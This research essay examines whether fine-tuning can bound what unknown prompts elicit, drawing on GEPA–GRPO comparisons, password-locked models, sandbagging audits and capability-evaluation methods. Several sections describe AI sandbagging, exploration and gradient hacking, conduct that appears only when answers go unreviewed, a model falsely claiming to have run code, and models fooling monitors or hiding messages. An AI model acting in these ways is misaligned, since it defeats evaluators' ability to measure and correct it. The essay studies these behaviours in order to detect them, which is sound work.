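GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat it by 6 points on average and by up to 19, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA's full searches used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

The average also combines very uneven results. HotpotQA and HoVer, which use nearly the same search system, account for more than 90% of the total lead. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead is less than one point. GRPO won on AIME-2025 by nine correct answers out of 150, on only 30 different problems. That win could easily be due to chance, as could GEPA's leads on IFBench and LiveBench-Math.

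The leads on the two search tasks are too large to dismiss that way. But GEPA also had better information than GRPO on those tasks, because its feedback listed the documents the system still had to find, while GRPO received only a number.

### How good was the training run?

The GRPO run trained a rank-16 LoRA on all the attention and MLP matrices. Given the model's dimensions, that is about 44 million trainable weights, or half a percent of the total. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵. Each of the 500 steps used four questions with 12 attempts per question, and Agrawal and colleagues checked validation scores every 20 steps so they could stop early.

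These settings are sensible. Agrawal and colleagues used a learning rate ten times the 10⁻⁶ they used for full fine-tuning, in line with the ratio that Thinking Machines found for LoRA. LoRA also doesn't seem to be the main problem, since GEPA had a similar lead over full fine-tuning on a shorter version of HoVer, though that check covered only one task. But they tried several learning rates, drift penalties and clipping limits by hand instead of running a systematic sweep, and their table gives no spread across seeds.

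The findability inequality is false for this run. The run was still a realistic size, and a careful evaluator might well have stopped there. An evaluator who then reported 43.33 as the highest score any prompt could get from Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA would have been at least 19 points too low.

The existence claim still holds, because GEPA's prompts consist mostly of general advice, which context distillation can usually copy into weights. The advice also seems to be more about the tasks than about one model's quirks, since prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points.

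### Longer and better-tuned runs

Ziems and colleagues compared MIPROv2, an older prompt optimizer that searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples, with GRPO. They tested two models on three tasks, with three seeds for each model-task pair. GRPO scored higher in three of the six pairs, MIPROv2 scored higher in two, and they tied in one. The prompt search took 1.4 hours on one GPU on average, compared with 18.7 hours on two GPUs for GRPO.

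In one case, training seems to have gained little because of the prompt it started from. On a four-search version of HoVer, GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's score only from 59.5 to 60.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 63.4. When Ziems and colleagues ran GRPO with MIPROv2's prompt, the score rose to 68.3. They suggest that a weak model rarely produces good attempts for GRPO to reinforce, and that a better prompt leads to more of them.

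Tuning also helped. On the same task with Qwen3 8B, GRPO scored 71.0, while a version that grouped whole attempts together, with a different loss function and retuned group and batch sizes, scored 75.3. A gain of 4.3 points would not close GEPA's lead on the search tasks, but the comparison is loose because the two versions of HoVer use different measures.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative follow-up, and Agrawal is one of its three lead authors. The team trained Qwen3 8B by reinforcement learning for much longer, following the method of Khatri and colleagues. In one task, CodeIO, the model had to predict what a Python function returns. In another, HoVer-hard, it had to write a search query that finds the articles still needed to check a claim.

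| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Original model, GEPA's prompt | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, original prompt | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA's prompt, then reinforcement learning with it | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Alternating between GEPA and reinforcement learning | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Training clearly beat GEPA's prompts on both tasks. The CodeIO scores come from step 1,100, after about 280,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times as many as in the original comparison. Training reached almost the same scores with or without GEPA's prompt as a starting point, so the run without it had apparently learned whatever the prompt supplied. The findability claim predicts this result for an unknown prompt.

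A training run that outscores GEPA has beaten only the best prompt GEPA happened to find, so such wins are weaker evidence for findability than GEPA's wins are against it.

Prompt search can also improve a model that has already been trained. On another set of HoVer-hard questions, the trained model scored 16.4%, and running GEPA afterwards raised this to 19.3%. Alternating training and GEPA gave 21.2%. None of this contradicts line 4 of the argument, which concerns prompts for the original model. But an evaluator who wants to know the most that users could get from a model they can both train and prompt should search over both weights and prompts.

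The alternating method also reached the training run's best score in a third as many steps on both tasks. It needed about half as many rollouts in total, including GEPA's. Tiwari and colleagues tried replacing the reward-based updates with distillation from GEPA's prompts. On HoVer, the distilled model did better than the prompts alone but leveled off well below the alternating method.

### A score and an explanation

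A pass-or-fail score usually carries less than its maximum of one bit. If attempts succeed with probability p, the average information in one score is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit when the probability of passing, p, is 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. Feedback that names the one missing article out of a million carries about 20 bits, and the model that reads it can turn it into a general rule.

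GRPO also works poorly when successes are rare. If every attempt in a group fails, each score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a run with 2,000 groups of 12, the size of the run that GEPA beat, would have only about 24 groups with any success. At one success in a million, the run would have about a 2% chance of producing even one.

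Tiwari and colleagues tested such a case. They gave a small Qwen3 model a list of connections between numbered points and asked it for a path between two of them. The starting point had 25 branches, and only one led to the goal. The model solved none of 50 problems with 16 attempts at each. During reinforcement learning, its success rate stayed near zero for about 250 steps, or 64,000 rollouts, and then began to improve. A run of 24,000 rollouts would have ended long before the improvement began, and an evaluator could have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

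When training alternated with GEPA, the reward began to rise around step 50. The feedback showed where each proposed path went wrong, so GEPA could improve the prompts before the model had solved anything. The model solved only a few problems with the first prompts, but training could reinforce those successes.

The advantage here comes more from the feedback than from the prompts. If a prompt search received only scores, and every candidate prompt scored zero, it would be stuck too. Training can also use text feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt a programming problem, then trained it by on-policy context distillation with the resulting error messages in the teacher's prompt.

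On a set of competitive programming problems, this method brought Qwen3 8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The method can also learn before the first success. On problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, it found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method, which trains a model to give the answer on its first try that it would have given after feedback.

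When GEPA beat GRPO, the two methods therefore differed in their signals as well as their search spaces. Much of GRPO's shortfall probably belongs to the second of the three brackets, which concerns what the training signal conveys. A fairer test of weights against prompts would give both searches the same error messages and lists of missing documents.

### Prompt searches that found little

Later uses of GEPA have had mixed results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a math benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt did this partly by specifying the expected answer format, which turned near misses into correct answers. The result comes from one search, so it doesn't show how much GEPA's results vary from run to run.

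*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) aimed to make Qwen3 8B endorse a user's actions only when a human respondent had. The prompt optimizer GEPA found no prompt better than the original in about 8,000 evaluations. In *p1* (2026), GEPA barely improved on the original model on a varied set of reasoning problems and tended to memorize its training questions. A different prompt optimizer, trained on a few well-chosen problems, got better results, so there were better prompts that GEPA had not found.

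GEPA can also improve a score by making the model's behavior less varied. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA made Qwen3 8B a stronger game player, but the number of different games in 200 matches against one opponent fell from 96 to 6. The paper concludes that closing the remaining skill gap requires changing the weights.

Prompt search can also miss the best prompts, so an evaluator can't treat GEPA's best score as the limit of what prompting can achieve, just as they can't treat a single training run's score as the limit of what training can achieve.

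### A run that lost to a plain instruction

Prompts can also look good because the training run was poor. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) tried to get Mistral 7B to answer in under 50 words. The original model's answers averaged 303 words. They averaged 55 with an instruction in the prompt and 346 after LoRA training on short answers.

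The median was only 76 words; the average was higher because the trained model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Park and colleagues trained only some of the attention matrices and say that they did not look for the best training settings. They also knew the instruction in advance, because they had used it to generate the training answers. The result counts against this one run but is almost no evidence about findability in general.

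### The chess dispute

The same question about the quality of a training run had come up in 2024 over Chapman's chess experiment. In *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*, Chapman gave the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo the moves of a game and asked for the next one. Some prompts listed all the moves in one message in standard notation, while others split them between alternating user and model messages.

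Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%, depending on the prompt. Chapman then fine-tuned the model separately on each prompt format, using the best of several sampled moves as training examples. This mostly removed the differences caused by the wording of the instructions, but models trained on alternating messages still made more illegal moves than those trained on the other layout.

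GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, played legal moves more reliably than any of the fine-tuned chat models. Without any fine-tuning, it made illegal moves only about 0.25% of the time as black and 0.1% as white. But Chapman couldn't confidently say whether its legal moves were better or worse than those the chat model made with its best prompts.

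Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the fine-tuning may simply have been too weak. In Roger's own experiments, fine-tuning had worked badly with too few passes through the data or the wrong learning rate, and results had varied between runs. Roger asked:

- how many sampled moves Chapman had chosen each training example from, and whether training on expert moves would close the gap
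- how many examples the training used
- whether Chapman had searched over learning rates and numbers of passes
- whether each result came from a single run

Roger also wondered whether full fine-tuning would do better, suspecting that OpenAI's service used a very small LoRA, which outsiders couldn't check. The result might also have been specific to chess, because GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on a huge number of games in standard notation. The post now has the more modest title Roger proposed, but Chapman did not answer the questions in the comments.

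Without those answers, the experiment is evidence only against the particular runs. It may even support the existence claim. If the chat model and the Instruct model have the same architecture, which OpenAI has not confirmed, then weights that almost always produce legal moves exist and Chapman's runs didn't reach them. The experiment also doesn't directly compare prompting with training, because the best player had different weights.

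Later that year, the blogger Dynomight tried to make GPT-4o, another chat model, play better chess. The prompt changes that helped most were adding three examples and having the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next (Willison, 2024). Together with other prompt changes, they brought GPT-4o almost to the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Repeating the moves puts a game split across chat messages back into one list, so an evaluator could have tested the same method on Chapman's fine-tuned models.

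## How reliably does fine-tuning recover an ability known to be present?

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations very reliably recovers an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model, sometimes from a single demonstration. It is less reliable when the demonstrations are poor, or when the model learns only from rewards and almost never succeeds. Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to recover, because a deliberately hidden one is usually behind a simple switch.

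### Locking an ability behind a password

Chapman's scores couldn't settle the chess dispute, because nobody knew how well the chat model could play with the best possible prompt. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by building a model that does well only when a password is in the prompt. They then fine-tune the model without the password and compare its new score with the score the password gives:

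share recovered = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If the locked model scores 10% without the password and 40% with it, the password unlocks 30 percentage points. If fine-tuning then raises the score without the password to 37%, it has recovered 27 of those 30 points, or 90%.

The founding study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. An ability the model has is still hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

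They locked each model in three steps:

1. Collect good answers to a task.
2. Train a weaker model to imitate those answers, so that it makes genuine but poor attempts.
3. Fine-tune a strong model to give the good answers when the password is present and the weaker model's answers when it is absent.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. 80% of the prompts paired with poor answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model learned to answer well only when given the right one.

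### What good demonstrations recover

Greenblatt and colleagues then trained the locked models on new problems with good answers, without using the password.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Source of demonstrations | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | GPT-4 | Close to the password score |
| Competition math | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | GPT-4 | Close to the password score |
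| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Reference explanations | Well below the password score |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Correct answers | Close to the password score |

On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. According to a talk on the study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, eight examples were enough to recover most of it in math. An earlier forum post, *Password-locked models*, predicted that good demonstrations would unlock such models very quickly.

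Recovery on MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because each demonstration is only one of four letters, which carries at most 2 bits of information. A complete program carries far more and is harder to memorize.

The shortfall in explaining errors came from the demonstrations. The locked model had learned its good explanations from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which does better than a model trained to imitate the reference explanations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used explanations from the reinforcement-learning model as demonstrations, the score nearly matched the password score. Suitable weights therefore existed, and the optimizer could reach them. But those explanations show what the locked model does when it sees the password, so an evaluator who doesn't know the password would not have them.

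Weak demonstrations caused a similar problem. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B itself, but they often stayed far below the password score no matter how many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests for dangerous abilities in Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

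Training on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked abilities in others. In math, training on 512 problems from a single area, such as algebra, worked as well as training on all areas. A model locked on both code and math usually recovered both after training on one, often even when each subject had its own password, though on MMLU the results varied by subject.

These results depended on many passes over the data. With one demonstration, Greenblatt and colleagues tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes, and with eight they tried 32, 64 and 128. An evaluator who made a single pass over eight examples would take at most eight steps, which would barely change the weights at the same learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Greenblatt and colleagues also chose the number of passes by the average score on the test problems, which slightly favors fine-tuning.

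### Recovery from rewards alone

When nobody can write good demonstrations but a program can check answers, training has to start from the locked model's own poor attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In one method, expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems and was then trained on its best 64 answers. This cycle was repeated 50 times. In another, iterated DPO, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and training made the better answer more probable and the worse one less so. This cycle was repeated 12 times.

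Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors, even though the locked models imitated a model with only a billion parameters. The methods did worse in math, where that small model is very bad, and failed when the locked model produced tokens from a fixed random distribution.

The selection step in expert iteration helps explain the difference. If the locked model solves 10% of problems, 640 attempts yield about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the next training set of 64. If it solves 1%, they yield about six, and randomly chosen wrong answers fill the other 58 places. The same shortage of successes slowed reinforcement learning on the path-finding puzzles.

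A few better demonstrations can get training past this stage. When Greenblatt and colleagues first trained a locked model on a small number of answers from a medium-strength model, reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps. Stopping the imitation earlier than the validation scores indicated also helped, perhaps because a model that copies mediocre answers too closely produces less varied answers for reinforcement learning to select from.

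The choice of method also mattered. Greenblatt and colleagues had difficulty getting PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to work at all.

### Stronger locks

A lock added by fine-tuning could be unusually easy to remove, since fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a toy task. The model had to apply a sequence of simple functions, drawn from a set of 32, to four digits. Without the password, half the functions did nothing.

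Models that had been locked throughout training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that first learned the task and were locked afterwards. A small number of demonstrations was still enough to unlock them.

Circuit breaking is another way to strengthen a lock. It trains the model's internal representations, as well as its outputs, to change when the password is absent. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a model trained this way, on the assumption that it resists elicitation better than an ordinary locked model.

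Evidence on whether prompting can also open these locks is mixed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities. Activation steering, which adds vectors to the model's internal state while it runs, could not. *Reference-Grafting* disputes the steering result. Its own version of steering matched fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models, but the method's assumptions did not hold for circuit-broken models.

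In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones. Prompting didn't reliably bring out the hidden performance, but training on a single correct demonstration of the evaluation task consistently did in every underperforming model.

### How small a change is enough

If an ability is already present, training may need to change very little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures this by training only a random selection of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The results held across several model families and kinds of task.

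A hundred 16-bit numbers can hold 1,600 bits, about as much as a prompt of 96 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. So training may have to add about as much information as a good prompt contains, which makes it more plausible that fine-tuning can do what such a prompt does.

However, the gap in these experiments is between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of it shows that a tiny run can nearly match a large run. If some prompt worked better than the large run, the percentage would be just as high, even though both runs fell short of what the model could do. The password experiments don't have this problem because the model's score with the password is a benchmark that doesn't depend on fine-tuning.

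### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning can also raise a score by teaching the model something new, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the ability was already present. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing teaching a new ability from recovering an existing one by how much information the model absorbs from the training data.

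Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, and one of them also has the answers. The first person sends the answers one at a time, using a code that gives short messages to answers the model considers likely. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. The cost of sending an answer, in bits, is the model's loss on it just before that training step. Excess description length (EDL) is the total cost minus what it would cost to send the same number of new answers with the final model:

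EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

For example, suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples. Both start at a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.2.

- The first model stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops straight to 0.2. The total cost is 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.2 = 218 bits, so its EDL is 218 − 200 = 18 bits.
- The second model improves steadily over the whole run. Its average loss is 1.1 bits, so its EDL is 1,100 − 200 = 900 bits.

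The two models end up equally good, but the second had to absorb 50 times as much information. It seems to have been learning something new, while the first seems to have already had the ability and needed only to be shown which of its abilities to use.

Donoway and colleagues explain the difference with two simplified cases. If a model is choosing among 1,024 rules it already knows, one well-chosen example may eliminate all but one, which removes 10 bits of uncertainty. But if a task consists of 100 separate facts, and each example teaches one of them at random, seeing them all takes about 519 examples on average. Teaching can therefore speed up as the model learns the last missing facts, whereas elicitation gives diminishing returns from the start.

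In the experiments they summarize, EDL per token fell steadily with more data when the model already had the ability, but rose at first when it didn't. Teaching a model a prerequisite skill, such as multiplication, made learning a later task look like elicitation and cut the information required by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same pattern in arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It also reports that a few bits from one example could sometimes recover much of a model's best performance.

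EDL is a good way to interpret a successful run, but it is little help in interpreting a failed one. If the model never improves on new examples, encoding the labels during training takes about as many bits as encoding them with the final model, so EDL is close to zero. That happens with random labels, where there is nothing to learn, but it would also happen on the hidden-parity task, which does have a rule to learn. EDL also depends on the optimizer and learning rate, and so far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning.

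A model can also improve quickly at first because it learns the answer format from a few examples, whether or not it has the underlying ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself.

### Training a random fraction of the parameters

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned the same idea into a test for hidden behaviors. They train a model on examples of a behavior while changing only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. If the model already has a tendency toward the behavior, it should pick it up with fewer parameters than a model that doesn't. They measure

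recovery = score with a fraction of the parameters trained / score with all of them trained

Kane and colleagues first built five versions of Qwen3 8B that misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for instance, failed to mention obvious dangers. Each had a control version that always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks drew out the bad behavior at about the same rate from the misbehaving versions and their controls. But when the researchers trained 5% of the parameters on open examples of the behavior, the version that already had it learned it to a greater degree than its control in all five cases.

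Training too many parameters erased the difference between the two versions, because both then learned the behavior easily. This made the test less informative about what the original model would do. When too few parameters were trained, neither version learned anything.

Kane and colleagues also tested behaviors that nobody had deliberately hidden. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has no means of running. None of their ordinary test prompts triggered this, but a large automated search had found prompts that did. The search had found none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, recovery was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviors.

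The fine-tuning result agreed with an independent search over prompts, which is encouraging, but it covers only three behaviors in one model. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behavior. They also needed examples of the behavior they were looking for.

A poor result on this test doesn't mean that no prompt would work, either. Gemma 3 27B needed at least 25% of the parameters to learn to answer English questions in Greek, compared with 5% to learn to express distress, but it would very probably answer in Greek if asked. The test measures how readily a model adopts a behavior, which can be very different from whether the right instruction would produce it.

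### How closely do locked abilities resemble unprompted ones?

Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than most models whose abilities nobody has found a prompt for. Their training included many good answers to the locked task, along with a simple rule about when to give them. *Reference-Grafting* found that the lock acts through a small, low-rank change at the point where the model selects its answer, and that reversing this change restores the ability. An ordinary model may have no such change to reverse. It may have the pieces of a skill without ever having been trained to put them together.

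Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar point about salience, meaning how readily a model produces good answers. They warn that training may need many more examples when good answers are less salient, which makes their results less informative about ordinary failures to find a prompt. Training with rewards may also work less well outside their experiments, because their locked models gave poor answers that still imitated good ones, so some attempts succeeded and training could reinforce them.

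In a commentary on the study, however, Roger and Greenblatt point out that ordinary models are not trained to do badly, and that fine-tuning on good answers in a few subjects often improves a model across many. An ability that training has merely neglected could therefore be easier to bring out than a locked one. A model that actively worked against its own training would be a different and possibly harder case.

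The password also contains no information about the task, unlike most useful prompts. It only selects between two ways of answering, and fine-tuning on a few demonstrations can make the same selection. Reference documents and GEPA's prompts do contain task information. The definition of possessing an ability excludes prompts that supply it, but users can still write such prompts, so fine-tuning's success at replacing passwords doesn't show that it can replace prompts that contain task information.

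If we treat GEPA's prompt as the password, the reinforcement learning run recovered only 5% of the hidden performance on HotpotQA and 20% on HoVer. Longer runs on similar tasks did overtake GEPA's prompts, so some of this gap may reflect how much training it takes to learn from rewards rather than a permanent limit.

Passwords make prompting look worse than it is in one respect, though. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to ignore wrong passwords, so a near miss doesn't show a searcher that they are getting closer. With ordinary prompts, a slightly better instruction often gets a slightly better score, which is how GEPA makes progress.

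Reasoning in Qwen2.5 is a more natural example because nobody hid it. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version, as did training a rank-1 LoRA. With the same solutions, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved only slightly or got worse, even though their validation loss fell.

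The smaller models may have lacked the ability, or they may have had it and needed different training. With a password-locked model, the experimenter could find out by entering the password. No known prompt allows that check here, and an evaluator looking for an undiscovered ability wouldn't have one either.

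## When does a fine-tuning result limit what unknown prompts could do?

A fine-tuning result limits what unknown prompts could do only if there is evidence of how far the training run might have fallen short. If the evaluator already has the prompt, a simple procedure guarantees that training does at least about as well as that prompt. No such guarantee exists for unknown prompts, so a limit on them depends on checks of the training run and on a safety margin. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss pass only some of these checks.

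### Training with a known prompt in place

The evaluator starts from the original weights and puts the prompt before every query, in training and in testing. LoRA starts from the original weights automatically, because its initial weight change is zero. The first checkpoint (saved version of the model) is then the original model with the prompt, so it scores the same as the prompt. If the evaluator keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out questions, the result can't be worse than the prompt, apart from sampling error.

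Suppose the prompt scores 60%, and the checkpoints at steps 0, 100, 200 and 300 have true scores of 60%, 66%, 58% and 45%. The final model is 15 points worse than the prompt, but the best checkpoint is 6 points better. If every training step lowered the score, the evaluator would keep the checkpoint from step 0 and still have 60%.

Sampling error matters because held-out scores are only estimates. If each estimate is within ε of the true score, then

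true score of chosen checkpoint ≥ true score of prompt − 2ε

The chosen checkpoint's held-out score may be too high by ε and the first checkpoint's too low by ε, so the chosen one could be worse than the first by up to 2ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of k checkpoints' scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of held-out questions. With 20 checkpoints and 1,000 questions, ε is about 5.8 points at 95% confidence, which allows a loss of almost 12 points. With 10,000 questions, the possible loss is less than 4 points. Actual losses are usually much smaller, partly because all the checkpoints answer the same questions, so an easy set raises all their scores.

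The guarantee comes from measuring the prompt, so it would hold even if the learning rate were absurd or the weight changes were random. Suppose a prompt nobody has written would get 80% from the original model. None of the checkpoints includes that prompt, so the measured score is still 66%. On HotpotQA, for instance, the procedure could have kept the GRPO run from ending much below its starting prompt's score, but it would not have revealed GEPA's much better prompt.

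### Hubinger's case for trusting fine-tuned evaluations

Evan Hubinger's 2023 argument for fine-tuning addresses a different danger, that a model might deliberately do badly on a test. If evaluators only prompt the model, nothing penalizes a wrong answer, so a model that recognizes the test can give any answer. During fine-tuning, gradient descent should remove a tendency to answer badly if that tendency raises the loss.

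Reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the model takes, so a model could hide an ability by never taking the action that would earn the reward. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. Training on demonstrations prevents it because the data already contains the right actions. To resist that kind of training, a model would have to manipulate its own gradients, which Hubinger calls gradient hacking. For example, it might check whether its goals had changed and fail badly if they had, so that any change to its goals would raise the loss.

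Hubinger expects this to be very difficult, because the model would have to predict how changes to its weights would affect its own thinking. Evaluators can therefore probably trust capability tests that train on demonstrations until models are well into the superhuman range, unless a model can edit its own weights or record commitments in a database. When people can only demonstrate a task poorly, Hubinger suggests training on those demonstrations first, then using reinforcement learning to improve on them.

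This is a strong argument against deliberate underperformance, but it assumes that gradient descent will find the ability if the model doesn't resist. Gradient descent fails to find a hidden parity even without resistance. A reader also pointed out that reinforcement learning can reveal abilities that human demonstrations miss, such as exploiting a bug in the video game Q*bert to get an enormous score. Finding some way to do a task and doing it as people do are separate abilities, as Hubinger agreed, so an evaluator who wants an upper limit has to account for both.

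### The ordinary failures

Redwood Research replied in 2025 that it worried about "more boring failures" than gradient hacking, including a shortage of demonstrations, which are expensive when experts have to write them. Suppose a developer randomly assigns five of ten dangerous tasks to training and the other five to testing. A task such as secretly cooperating with another model has an even chance of being left out of training. If it is left out, a low score on it may show only that training on the other five tasks didn't help.

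Even a task that appears in training may have little effect on the average loss. If a model has a loss of 0.1 on 997 training tasks and 2.3 on the other three, its average loss is 0.1066. Lowering the loss on those three to 0.1 would reduce the average by less than 0.007, so a training run could look finished without the model having learned them. This is a serious problem if any of the three tasks is dangerous.

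Demonstrations can also be worse than the model's own best strategy. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that recognizes who runs an anonymous Twitter account from the style and content of the posts, and uses this to convince a monitoring system that it is not in a test. A person writing demonstrations in a hurry probably wouldn't think of that. Reinforcement learning might find such strategies, but there may be too many to search. For instance, there are many ways to hide a message in ordinary text, and people may not be able to guess which ones a particular model is good at. Human effort can make up for some of this, since a person can spend a week demonstrating a task that an AI agent does in five minutes.

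The hardest case is an ability that a model gains in context and that gradient descent can't train directly. Redwood Research imagines a model with a recurrent memory, which it updates as it works. Training on tasks that last days might let it keep learning for a month. Developers might be unable to train that ability directly, because the standard method for computing gradients through such a memory often fails to converge over long sequences. This is speculation about a future design, but long tasks are hard to train on with any design. If one attempt takes a month, developers can fit only 12 successive rounds of attempts and training into a year, however many copies of the model work in parallel.

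Redwood Research also gives an argument that supports Hubinger. If little information distinguishes the test from a situation in which the model would do well, a few training examples may be enough to make it do well on the test. The weight change would only have to suppress the cues of the test and imitate those of the other situation. Nobody knows whether gradient descent does this, but it would explain why fine-tuning so easily takes the place of a password. The argument is much weaker for prompts that contain information about the task.

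### Conditions for a defensible limit

To turn a fine-tuned score into a limit, an evaluator has to defend a claim of this form:

best score from any prompt ≤ fine-tuned score + margin

The strength of the claim depends on the evidence that the margin is large enough. Most of that evidence comes from ruling out ways the run could have failed.

The training signal has to reward the ability in question. An evaluator using rewards can count how many attempts earned one, and an evaluator using demonstrations can check that the demonstrations are better than anything the model already produces. These checks can show that the run had something to learn from, but there may still be a better strategy that the model never tried and the demonstrators didn't know.

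A sweep over learning rates and seeds rules out a badly chosen rate or an unlucky run as the cause of a low score. But the runs usually share a dataset, loss function and training method, so a weakness in any of these lowers every score.

The evaluator should also train and test with several prompt formats, since Chapman's fine-tuned chess players did worse with some layouts than others. Prompts for the original model also need testing. Suppose the original model scores below the fine-tuned model with each of 50 prompts drawn at random from the kind that users write. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of such prompts would make the original model do better than the fine-tuned one. That is reassuring if one user makes a few attempts, but a million attempts could still include more than 50,000 that do better. To show with the same confidence that the share is below one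 in a million, the evaluator would have to test about three million prompts without finding one that does better.

The score should also have stopped rising with more data and more steps. If training on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples gives 50%, 58%, 62% and 64%, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the score will never pass 66% if that pattern continues. If each doubling had added 5 points, there would be no sign of a limit. Each point on the curve needs its own complete run, because a decaying learning rate makes any single run level off. A flat curve rules out the possibility that the run was merely too short or had too little data, but the score could still rise late, as it did on the path-finding puzzles after 64,000 rollouts, or a different training method could score higher.

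A planted ability, such as one locked behind a password, tests the whole procedure. Fine-tuning worked best among the methods *The Elicitation Game* compared on such locks, but success with an easy lock is weak evidence about a hard task. The planted ability should take about as many steps as the real one, and the locked model should succeed about as rarely as the model does on the real task. Ideally, the prompt that unlocks the ability should also contain as much information as a useful prompt for the real task would.

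If training recovers all of ten varied planted abilities, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Redwood Research says such a test can only show recovery up to a level of performance researchers already know how to produce, so it can't cover abilities nobody has seen.

The safety margin has to cover any uncertainty that remains after the other checks, so whether a model passes can depend on which past failures the evaluator considers relevant. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 45% and the danger threshold is 60%. If tests with planted abilities and prompt searches have shown fine-tuning falling short by up to 8 points, the estimated limit is 53% and the model passes. Counting GEPA's 19-point lead over GRPO on HotpotQA as a comparable case would raise the limit to 64%, and the model would fail.

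A participant in the 2024 forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* argues that evaluators can't give strict guarantees about future elicitation methods, but could estimate a range of possible scores and act if its 95% upper limit crosses the threshold. This goal is more realistic, but the 95% figure means little unless the estimate draws on many past cases in which people searched hard for better prompts after a training run.

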